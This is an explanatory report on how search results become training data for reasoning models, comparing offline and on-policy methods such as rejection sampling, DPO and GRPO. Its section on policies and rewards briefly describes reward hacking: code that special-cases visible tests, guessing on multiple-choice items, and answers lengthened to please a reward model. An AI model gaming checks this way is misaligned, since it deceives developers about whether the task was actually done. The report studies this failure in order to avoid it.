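# Offline and On-Policy Training of Reasoning Models: Distribution Shift and Reward Hacking When Search Results Become Training Data

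## How search results become training data

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it gives an answer. Developers make one by taking a model already trained on a large amount of text and training it further on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. This training needs thousands of worked solutions, and paying people to write them is expensive, so models write most of them. A model attempts each problem many times, a program sorts the good attempts from the bad, and the attempts become training data.

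Developers can train the model offline, on solutions that were all collected beforehand, or online, where the model writes new solutions throughout training and learns from each batch as it comes. This choice affects which mistakes the model makes once it works by itself and how a fault in the checking program gets into the model.

### One problem, two pipelines

Suppose a model is asked how many positive divisors 360 has. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, a divisor can have zero to three factors of 2, zero to two factors of 3, and zero or one factor of 5, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 divisors. The model attempts the problem 16 times, choosing its words with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Three attempts end in 24. In several of the other thirteen, the model omits the case where a prime is absent, multiplies 3 × 2 × 1 and answers 6.

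In the first pipeline, a program compares each final answer with 24 and keeps only the three solutions that match. It filters solutions to tens of thousands of other problems the same way and saves the ones it keeps to disk. Developers later train a model, either the one that wrote the solutions or a different one, to reproduce them word for word. The three saved solutions to the divisor problem do not change during training.

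The second pipeline starts from the same 16 attempts and the same scores, 1 for three of them and 0 for thirteen. The training program immediately uses the scores to make the three good solutions a little more probable and the thirteen bad ones a little less, then discards the batch. When the problem comes up again, the altered model writes 16 new solutions, of which perhaps five are correct. The mistakes have changed as well. The model may have stopped answering 6 and started answering 23 because it leaves out 360 itself.

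*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a mathematics model from Peng Cheng Laboratory in China, compares offline and on-policy training and gives practical reasons for preferring offline training. Generating solutions is often the slowest part of the work. With a stored dataset, developers can generate solutions once and then train as often as they like with different settings, and no machine has to wait for another. The report also acknowledges two drawbacks. The best solutions in the dataset limit what the model can learn from it, and the model drifts away from whatever generated the data.

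### Policies, rewards and the words for where data come from

Both pipelines treat the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the problem and everything written so far. With $x$ for the problem, $y$ for a solution and $\theta$ for the model's weights, the probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

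$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

One complete attempt, with its reasoning and its answer, is a *trajectory*. The divisor problem produced 16 of them.

The *checker* is the program that decides whether a trajectory passes. For mathematics it usually compares the final answer with a reference answer, and for programming it runs tests. Even comparing final answers takes some care, because a plain text match would reject 1/2 when the reference answer is 0.5. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore used a dedicated toolkit in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*.

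The *proxy reward* is the score that training uses, and the *true reward* is whether the model did the task as intended. Suppose one of the three passing solutions to the divisor problem gets 24 by dividing 360 by 15 for no reason. Its proxy reward is 1, but its true reward is 0. Getting a high proxy reward without doing the task is *reward hacking*. The standard example in programming is code that recognises the visible test cases and prints the expected outputs. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their mathematics data because a model can score on those by picking an option without any useful reasoning. In other runs, they replaced the checker with a trained reward model that scored chat answers, and the answers grew longer during training because the reward model scored longer answers higher. A flawed checker can do damage in either pipeline, since the model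 imitates a bad solution in the first and gets a reward for it in the second.

Trajectories are *on-policy* if the current version of the model in training wrote them, and *off-policy* if they came from anything else, such as an older version, another model or a search procedure. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models after their initial training, that part of the literature also calls data "on-policy" when they come from the checkpoint at which training began. This report uses the strict sense from here on. In that sense, a file of the model's own solutions stops being on-policy after the first update, though at first the updated model differs only slightly from the version that wrote them.

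Offline training uses a dataset fixed before training starts, while online training generates new trajectories as the model changes. Lanchantin and colleagues place the two on a scale defined by $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. Training is fully online at $s=1$, where every batch is generated with the latest weights, and offline at $s=\infty$, where the generating model never changes. Anything in between is *semi-online*, and they tried values of 5, 10 and 100.

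Online runs are rarely exactly on-policy, for two reasons Lambert describes. First, laboratories generate text on one group of processors and update weights on another, with different software, so even two copies of a model with identical weights give slightly different probabilities. Second, one answer to a hard problem can run to 10,000 or 100,000 tokens, and waiting for the slowest answer in a batch leaves most of the hardware idle. Engineers therefore let the generating copy use slightly older weights, on the assumption that nearly on-policy data are good enough.

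### Search procedures

Sampling 16 solutions and checking them is a crude form of search. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n solutions, scores them and returns the best, which uses more computation per answer but leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Rejection sampling* also draws and scores solutions, then trains the model on the ones it selects. Lambert puts the usual number of samples at 10 to 30 or more per problem.

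The dataset depends on how developers choose which solutions to keep. If they keep every correct one, an easy problem contributes 16 solutions and the divisor problem only three, while a problem the model never solves contributes none. Selecting by graded score can also represent problems unevenly. In Lambert's toy example of five problems with four solutions each, taking the best solution to each problem covers all five, but taking the five best solutions overall includes two for one problem and none for another.

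*Tree search* branches from partial solutions instead of sampling whole ones independently. In *beam search*, the program keeps a small number of promising partial solutions, say four, and has the model extend each in four ways. It then scores the 16 results, keeps the best four and repeats the process. Because the solutions being scored are unfinished, the scores commonly come from a process reward model, a model trained to score the intermediate steps of a solution. A mistakenly low score early on can eliminate a partial solution that would have led to the right answer.

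*Monte Carlo tree search* spreads its effort less rigidly. The method comes from board games, and Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, give a clear account of it. Carried over to mathematics, each node of the tree is a partial solution and each branch is a possible next step. A single simulation starts at the bare problem and walks down the tree until it takes a step that nobody has tried yet. It adds that step to the tree, plays on to the end by some quick default method, and sees whether the result is a success. Then it goes back up and updates the counts on every branch it passed through. On the way down, the usual rule is to take the step $a$ from partial solution $s$ with the highest value of

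$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)}+c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

where $n(s)$ counts the visits to the partial solution, $n(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the step, $r(s,a)$ adds up the rewards that followed, and $c$ sets how much to favour the untried. Say the search has begun the divisor problem ten times by factorising 360, with six successes, and twice by listing divisors in pairs, with one success. With $c=1$ the two values are about 1.10 and 1.61. The next simulation goes to listing, although factorising has the better record, because two tries are little to go on.

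A search of this kind produces more than a single best solution, and what developers store from it matters. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the move that the search chose, and another on the share of visits that each move received. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale that chess players use. They explain that training on visit shares penalizes a network only slightly for confusing two moves of nearly equal merit, so it can prioritize accuracy where a wrong choice would do more harm.

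Strictly speaking, solutions from a tree search are off-policy even when the current model generated every step, because the search selects which steps to continue. The model might almost never produce the same solution when sampled without search.

### Expert iteration

When a search finds better solutions than the model does alone, one can train the model on those solutions and then search again with the improved model. Anthony and colleagues introduced this method in 2017 for the board game Hex, under the name *expert iteration*. The slow search is the "expert" and the fast neural network is the "apprentice". The loop runs as follows.

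1. Start with an apprentice, which may know nothing.
2. Let the apprentice play against itself, to produce a set of positions.
3. Run the search in each position and record which moves it favours.
4. Train a new apprentice to imitate those records.
5. Build a new expert by letting the search consult the new apprentice about which moves to examine first.
6. Return to step 2.

The apprentice can at best approach its current expert, but the fifth step improves the expert too, so the loop can keep making progress. In Hex, a search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one, whereas an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%.

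DeepMind's AlphaZero follows the same pattern. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a network to match the move probabilities from its own tree search and to predict who would win. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) groups the two systems together and treats search as the step that improves the policy. The earlier AlphaGo Zero had trained in rounds, and a new network began generating games only after beating the old one by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero dropped the rounds and always played with the latest weights. This kept its data current, but they were still off-policy because the search picked the moves.

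*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to language models reasoning in ordinary prose. Other researchers had already used expert iteration to find formal proofs, where a computer can verify every line, but STaR needed only an answer key. A model with 6 billion parameters saw a few worked examples and wrote out its reasoning for each question. Each round fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, then used the resulting model to write the next round's data. On a test of common-sense questions, the final model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that its developers had fine-tuned to answer directly.

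The loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems, since failed attempts give it nothing to learn from. Zelikman and colleagues got round this by showing the model the correct answer as a hint, letting it reason backwards, and then deleting the hint from the training example. These solutions are off-policy even though the same weights wrote them, because the model had a hint that it will not have when it solves problems by itself.

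### Three training rules

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) makes each token of a stored solution more probable. It minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The rule is plain imitation, and every solution in the file counts as a good one. It is closer to reinforcement learning than its name suggests, though. Zelikman and colleagues show that if the model samples solutions and receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the textbook update for raising its average score multiplies each wrong solution by zero. What remains is imitation of the right ones.

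*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) learns from pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for human judgements of which of two answers is better, but a checker can supply the pairs as well, by matching a solution that passed, $y_w$, with one that failed, $y_l$. Let $g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measure how much more probable a solution $y$ is now than under a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy from the start of training. The loss is

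$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference. Training should raise the good solution's probability relative to the bad one's, measured from their starting values. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly get the most weight. Only the gap between the two changes matters, and Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the bad solution's falling further. The divisor problem has 3 × 13 = 39 possible pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues tried training on every such pair and found no real advantage over picking one at random.

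The original recipe for DPO is offline, meaning that pairs are sampled from the starting model and labeled before training begins. The formula also allows pairs from another model, or from the current model at every step.

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) scores each solution against the others to the same problem. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a group of $G$ solutions with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the "advantage" of solution $i$ is

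$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the solution gets pushed up or down in proportion to it. The DeepSeek researchers took their rewards from a trained model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the version with a checker's 0 or 1, which fits the divisor problem. The mean reward there is 3/16, or about 0.19, and the standard deviation is about 0.39. Each correct solution has an advantage of 2.08 and each wrong one −0.48. Had only one of the 16 passed, its advantage would have been 3.87, so a rare success counts for a great deal. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to that update.

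The full rule discourages large changes to the model in two ways. It removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value when the model wrote the solution, which makes it safer to take several updates on one batch. It also penalizes the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the model and a reference copy.

### Three separate choices

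*DeepSeekMath* also writes all these rules in one form. Each rule takes solutions from some source and multiplies the push towards each token by a coefficient. For the divisor problem, rejection sampling gives three solutions a coefficient of 1 and the other thirteen a coefficient of 0. With GRPO, the coefficients are 2.08 and −0.48, leaving aside the KL penalty. In this form, a training method involves at least three largely separate decisions: where the data come from, how recent they are, and whether failed attempts are used.

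| Method | Who wrote the solutions | How recent they are | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a stronger model's solutions | another model | fixed before training | dropped |
| Rejection sampling, one round | the model itself | fixed before training | dropped |
| STaR | the model itself, sometimes with a hint | new each round | dropped |
| Online rejection sampling | the model itself | new at each update | dropped |
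| DPO, original recipe | the model itself | fixed before training | used, as the worse half of a pair |
| Offline training by Lu and colleagues | the model itself | fixed before training | used, with reward −1 |
| GRPO | the model itself | new at each update, or every few | used, with negative advantage |

A typical "SFT versus RL" experiment compares the first row with the last. One copy of a model imitates correct solutions from a stronger model, another copy trains with GRPO, and the second does better. But the second copy's training solutions came from the model itself, were fresh, and included failures, and any of these three differences could explain the result. The first difference has a theoretical explanation, since a model that has only seen another model's solutions can reach situations those solutions never covered, where its errors compound. The comparison alone doesn't show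 whether that happened.

Comparing each method in the table with the next is more informative. The DeepSeek researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with ordinary rejection sampling and with an online version that differed only in having the current model write the solutions. The two performed about equally early in training, but the online version later did clearly better. This is roughly what one would expect, because the current model and the starting model are nearly the same at first and write similar solutions. GRPO did better still, but the improvement can't be confidently attributed to its use of failed attempts, because this step also replaced a simple check of the answer with a trained reward model.

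Lu and colleagues trained a model offline on its own answers, a combination that the usual labels obscure. The model wrote eight answers to each of 6,068 hard problems once, before this stage of training began. The researchers dropped problems whose eight answers were all right or all wrong, along with some very long correct answers, and trained on 14,512 correct and 15,703 incorrect solutions. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 85.7% to 90.9%. Stale data from the model itself, including incorrect solutions, can evidently still help a strong model. However, they report no online run on the same problems, so the added benefit of fresh data is unknown.

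## What theory says about learning from another policy's data

The main argument for on-policy data comes from imitation learning, where a program learns a task such as steering a car by copying an expert's recorded actions. The recordings cover only the situations the expert got into. A learner that drifts towards the edge of the road reaches a situation it has never practised, steers worse there, and drifts further. For a language model, the situation is the problem plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. A model trained on another model's solutions practises continuing that model's partial solutions, but when it works alone it has to continue its own.

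### Compounding error

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ per step, averaged over the states the expert visits. With $J$ for the expected total cost, $\pi$ for the learner and $\pi^*$ for the expert,

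$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

The square arises because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can cause losses on up to $T$ steps. In the informal version of the argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), the first mistake falls on step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and a learner that never recovers then incurs loss on all $T-t+1$ remaining steps.

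If a model leaves the path of its training data with probability 0.001 at each token, the chance that it does so somewhere in a 500-token solution is $1-0.999^{500}$, or about 39%. In a 5,000-token solution, the chance is about 99%. If the model never returns to the path, it writes an average of 107 off-path tokens in the short solution and about 4,000 in the long one. Making the solution ten times as long therefore produces about 37 times as many off-path tokens.

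Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner first trains on the expert's recordings. Then it acts by itself, the expert labels every state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together. The cycle repeats. For a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ on its *own* states, the bound becomes

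$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u=1$, the two solutions above would contain 0.5 and 5 bad tokens on average.

This guarantee needs an expert who can label any state the learner reaches, and a learner that can achieve a low error rate on the pooled data. Mistakes must also be easy to recover from. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is again quadratic in $T$. Among language-model methods, on-policy distillation is the most similar to DAgger, since a teacher model scores each token the student writes. GRPO also trains on the student's own states, but it has only a score at the end instead of an expert's labels.

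The $T^2$ bound is too pessimistic for most reasoning models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) applies it to students that learn from a teacher's reasoning, treating reasoning steps as actions. But the square assumes that reward can be lost at every step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) writes the same bound, up to a constant, as $RT\epsilon$, where $R$ is the largest total reward. If a checker looks only at the final answer and gives 0 or 1, then $R=1$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. With 5,000 tokens and $\epsilon=0.001$, $T\epsilon=5$, so the bound still allows every solution to fail. The figure of 0.001 should cover only harmful departures from the teacher, which excludes changes like writing "so" where the teacher wrote "hence".

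The 99% figure also depends on the model never recovering from a mistake, but reasoning models sometimes do. In the divisor problem, a model might compute 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, start listing divisors as a check, reach 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, and notice that it has already found seven. Suppose a model that has gone wrong repairs its mistake with probability 0.01 at each token, so that a mistake lasts about 100 tokens on average. Departures and repairs then balance out. The chance of being off track levels off at 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%, within 500 tokens and is the same after 5,000.

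*A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on fixed expert solutions does not train a model to recover from unfamiliar states that its own outputs lead to. This is clearly true for clean, textbook-style solutions. It is less clear for long transcripts in which the teacher makes mistakes and recovers, although the student may make different mistakes.

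### When imitation does not compound

Foster and colleagues argue that much of the supposed gap between offline and online imitation comes from how the older analysis measured error. That analysis counts mismatched actions and treats $\epsilon$ as independent of $T$. Supervised fine-tuning instead maximises the sum of the token log probabilities, which is the log probability of the whole solution, so it fits the distribution over whole solutions. A long solution carries more evidence about the weights than a short one, so for a fixed number of solutions, the error rate per token can fall as the solutions get longer.

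They state the result in terms of the Hellinger distance $D_H$, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner can represent, taken as finite for simplicity, and $n$ the number of training solutions. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2(\text{learner},\text{source})\le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the learner's average reward falls short of the source's by at most $D_H$, a bound that does not include the length of the solutions. Foster and colleagues also prove that online imitation cannot improve on this kind of offline imitation without further assumptions. They trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. With small language models, the shortfall also stayed roughly flat, though the results were less clean.

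The result requires a bounded total reward and a learner that uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, its error can still grow with the square of the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without extra assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert.

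The result also assumes that the learner can represent the source exactly, which is doubtful when a small student copies a large teacher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the student can't, errors can grow with length after all. Even if the best student in the model class is at a squared distance of $\epsilon^2$ from the teacher, next-token training can return a student whose squared distance grows like $\epsilon^2T$, where $T$ is the sequence length. Asking the teacher for more labels does not avoid this, because the same limit applies to any training loss that adds up separate losses for each token, including the ones that online imitation uses.

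This favours sources that the student can nearly represent, and the nearest is the student itself. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the KL divergence from its passing solutions to all its solutions is exactly $\ln(1/p)$. For the divisor problem, with $p=3/16$, that is 1.67 nats for the whole solution, regardless of length. If another model's solutions diverge from the student's by only 0.01 nats per token, the total reaches 50 nats after 5,000 tokens.

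### Imitating one's own passing solutions

Rejection sampling on a model's own solutions is closely tied to REINFORCE, the textbook way of raising a policy's average reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give its gradient as

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, so higher is better. With a reward of 0 or 1, every failed solution drops out, as Zelikman and colleagues noted for STaR. What is left is

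$$\nabla J(\theta)=p_\theta(x)\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y\text{ passes}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the chance of solving problem $x$. The expectation is the fine-tuning gradient on passing solutions. At the first update the model has only just written those solutions, so a step of imitation and a step of REINFORCE go in the same direction on average. This holds if developers keep every passing solution and sum the loss over tokens. If they keep one solution per problem, the factor $p_\theta(x)$ disappears and hard problems count for more than they would under REINFORCE.

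From the second update on, imitation and REINFORCE differ because imitation still averages over the starting model's solutions, while REINFORCE averages over the current model's. Suppose two of the three stored solutions to the divisor problem factorise 360 and one lists divisors. A model that imitates them perfectly will factorise two times out of three, and then it has nothing more to learn from them. Under REINFORCE, a solution that has become more probable is sampled more often and its probability is raised again, so the proportions drift, usually towards one method. Fresh samples also include the model's newest mistakes, such as the answer 23, which the stored file does not contain.

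Failed attempts also affect training differently with on-policy data than with stored data. Most methods subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the group's average. For the divisor problem, this turns scores of 1 and 0 into 0.81 and −0.19. Han and Hu give the standard proof that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged on fresh data, because the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the model's own samples is zero. So with on-policy data, dropping the failures makes the gradient noisier but does not change its average direction. With stored data, the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is no longer zero once the model has changed, and including failures changes what the model learns to do.

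### Importance weights on long text

There is a standard way to use old solutions and still get the right gradient. One multiplies each solution by its *importance weight*,

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote it. A solution that is now twice as probable as when the old policy wrote it counts twice. The average comes out exactly right, provided the old policy could have written anything the current one might write. The weights also require the probability that the source gave to each solution. For tree search, the model's token probabilities do not supply this, because the search also decided which steps to continue.

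On long text, the product can become very large or very small. If the current model gives each token 1.001 times its old probability, the weight after 5,000 tokens is $1.001^{5000}$, or about 148. With a ratio of 0.999, it is about 0.007. Two solutions whose token probabilities have hardly changed can therefore have weights that differ by a factor of about 22,000, and the one with the larger weight determines the update.

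Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give the variance of the weight when the ratios at different tokens are independent:

$$\operatorname{Var}(w)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\chi_t^2)-1$$

where $\chi_t^2$ measures how much the two policies differ at token $t$. With a value of 0.001 throughout, the variance is 0.65 after 500 tokens and 147 after 5,000. By the usual rule of thumb, $n$ weighted samples are worth $n/(1+\operatorname{Var}(w))$ fresh ones, so 148 long solutions carry about as much information as one.

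GRPO avoids the product by giving each token only its own ratio. This keeps the variance low but biases the gradient. The ratio corrects for how likely the current model is to choose the next token, but not for how likely it was to reach that point in the text. Han and Hu describe the result as the exact gradient of a different objective, in which the current model chooses tokens in states that the old model visited. This is the same mismatch that DAgger was designed to remove, though it is much milder when the two policies are a few updates apart.

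*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) goes back to one ratio per solution, arguing that the reward also belongs to the whole solution. It takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, which turns a product of 148 over 5,000 tokens back into 1.001. The result is stable but no longer a true importance weight. Zhang and colleagues multiply the ratios only up to the current token, because later ones add noise without correcting anything. For two nearly identical policies, this cuts the variance at token 500 of a 5,000-token solution about tenfold, but it does not reduce the variance at the last token. Their proof requires an advantage that depends only on the text so far. Their experiments used one score for the whole solution, as GRPO does, so the proof does not strictly cover the method they ran.

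### Clipping and its costs

In practice, most training programs also limit the ratios. GRPO took its rule from an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). For a token with ratio $r$ and advantage $A$, training maximises

$$\min\big(rA,\;\operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" forces $r$ into the given range. Say $\varepsilon=0.2$. Once a token in a good solution has become 1.2 times as probable as when the old policy wrote it, it gets no further push from that batch.

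The rule restricts rare tokens the most. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it. Lambert points out that the rare token may be the key step of an argument, which the model then fails to learn. A variant called CISPO limits the weight but keeps the gradient for every token.

Clipping also biases the update as a whole. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) writes the PPO gradient as the unclipped off-policy gradient minus a bias term from the clipped tokens. A larger bias term indicates a staler batch, and the paper's method responds by taking smaller steps.

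Clipping also doesn't guarantee that training will improve the model. The theory behind PPO guarantees improvement if the old and new policies are close enough at every token. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the classical error bound for a solution of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token. The estimated improvement could be off by 1,677, when the largest possible reward is 1. The paper's own bounds are far tighter, but the best one in its worked comparison is still 4.1. These are worst cases, and models do improve in practice, but the formal guarantee explains little of that improvement.

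Li and colleagues also point out that the clipping rule puts no ceiling on the ratio when the advantage is negative. For example, a numerical glitch might make the training copy of the model give a token probability 0.9 when the copy that generated the text gave it 0.001. The ratio is then 900, and if the solution failed, the update pushes down that token's probability extremely strongly. They propose discarding any solution in which the two copies differ too much at even one token. Long solutions are more likely to be discarded because they have more tokens at which this can happen.

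Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive a more encouraging guarantee for GRPO with stale data. Let $\alpha$ be the stale policy that writes the solutions, $\pi_k$ the current policy and $\pi$ the updated one. Then

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_k)\;\ge\; L_\alpha(\pi)-2\,\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\alpha)-2\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi_k,\alpha)$$

where $L_\alpha(\pi)$ is the advantage that training maximises, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the stale policy's rewards, and TV is total variation, a distance between 0 and 1. Training on stale solutions therefore improves the model if the stale policy is close enough to the current one and the problem is neither too easy nor too hard. The multiplier on the first distance is about 3 for the divisor problem and about 18 for a problem that the stale policy solves once in a hundred attempts. The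 distances are between distributions over whole solutions, however, so even here a small drift per token adds up on long text.

### An off-policy reading of REINFORCE

All of this treats off-policy data as a fault to correct. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same update without assuming anything about where the solutions came from. In the paper, "group-relative REINFORCE" means REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline, which is GRPO without the ratios, the clipping and the division by the standard deviation.

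They start from a modest goal for each update: raise the average reward, minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_{\theta_t}$. The best policy for this goal multiplies the current probability of each solution by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. It follows that for any two solutions $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same problem, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$,

$$r_1-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y_1\mid x)}\;=\;r_2-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y_2\mid x)}$$

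With $\tau=1$, a passing solution should become $e\approx2.7$ times more probable relative to a failing one. This has to hold for every pair, whether the current model wrote the two solutions, an older version did, or a search found them. One can therefore take whatever solutions are at hand, square the difference between the two sides, add up over all pairs, and take one gradient step to reduce the total. That step is proportional to

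$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

which is exactly the group-relative REINFORCE update.

The derivation makes the update a reasonable step on any data, but it does not guarantee that many such steps lead to the best policy. Yao and colleagues demonstrate this with a choice between three actions. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, and a fixed source picks the actions 5%, 60% and 35% of the time, for an average reward of 0.53. The push on each action is its frequency times its reward above average, which comes to 0.02, 0.16 and −0.19. Because the data are fixed, these pushes never change, and the learner ends up always taking the second action instead of the best one. With fresh data, the average rises as the learner improves. Once it passes 0.8, the second action is below average, and the learner starts to shift from it to the first.

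If the reward were a checker's 0 or 1, the same fixed source would do less harm, because the learner would settle on the most common passing answer. The example still shows why coverage matters, because a solution that the source rarely produces gets little weight, however good it is.

Yao and colleagues recommend limiting the size of updates and choosing the data deliberately, for instance by dropping some of the worst solutions. They also argue that clipping matters much more in GRPO than importance weights do, because it keeps updates small. Limits are especially important for failed solutions. A solution's log probability has no lower bound, so a stored failure can keep changing the model long after the model has stopped writing anything like it. Lambert describes a method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, that leaves good solutions unweighted but gives bad ones an importance weight of at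 most 1. As a bad solution becomes improbable, its weight shrinks, which reduces its effect on the model.

### Forward and reverse KL

Imitation and on-policy training also differ in which errors they penalise most, because KL divergence is not symmetric. Imitation minimises the *forward* KL, which averages over the source's solutions and heavily penalises the student for giving low probability to any of them. On-policy training with a KL penalty or a bonus for randomness minimises a *reverse* KL, which averages over the student's solutions and penalises the student for those with low probability under the target.

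If the student can match the target exactly, both are zero at the same point, so the difference matters when it can't. Suppose a source solves the divisor problem by factorising 49% of the time and by listing divisors 49% of the time. In the remaining 2%, it switches method halfway and produces a confused solution. Suppose also that the student picks a method at the start and again halfway through, with the same probabilities each time, and cannot take its first choice into account.

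| | Factorises throughout | Lists throughout | Switches halfway | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Student with the lowest forward KL | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Student with the lowest reverse KL | 95% | 0.1% | 5% | 2.96 | 0.67 |

The imitator uses both methods and switches between them halfway through half of its solutions. The second student almost always factorises and rarely gets confused, though it could equally well have settled on listing, depending on where it started. The second student is clearly better when a model has to produce one correct answer. It is worse if a later problem is easy by listing and hard by factorising, or if developers want to sample many different solutions.

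### Why online training helps if both routes can reach the same optimum

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) compares two ways to train a policy on human preferences. Offline methods such as DPO fit the policy directly to pairs of answers. Online methods first fit a reward model to the same pairs, then train the policy on its own answers, scored by that reward model. The paper proves that both approaches produce the same policy if the policy and the reward model can express the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum. The new answers add no information because the reward model that scores them was trained only on the original pairs.

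Online training still did better in experiments. The researchers trained models to summarise posts, used the DPO loss for both routes, and had GPT-4o compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, offline DPO won 49.7% of comparisons, and a second pass over the same data raised this to 52.2%. Online training from the same starting point reached 56.1%, and online training on top of the offline model reached 59.3%. Each online run appears to have drawn its samples once, from the model it started with. If so, the differences reflect where the training summaries came from and what labelled them more than how recent the data were.

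The explanation that the paper's tests did not rule out is a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that judging an answer is simpler than producing one. A simple reward model takes less data to learn than a good policy. Once the reward model is learned, online training only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches among all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

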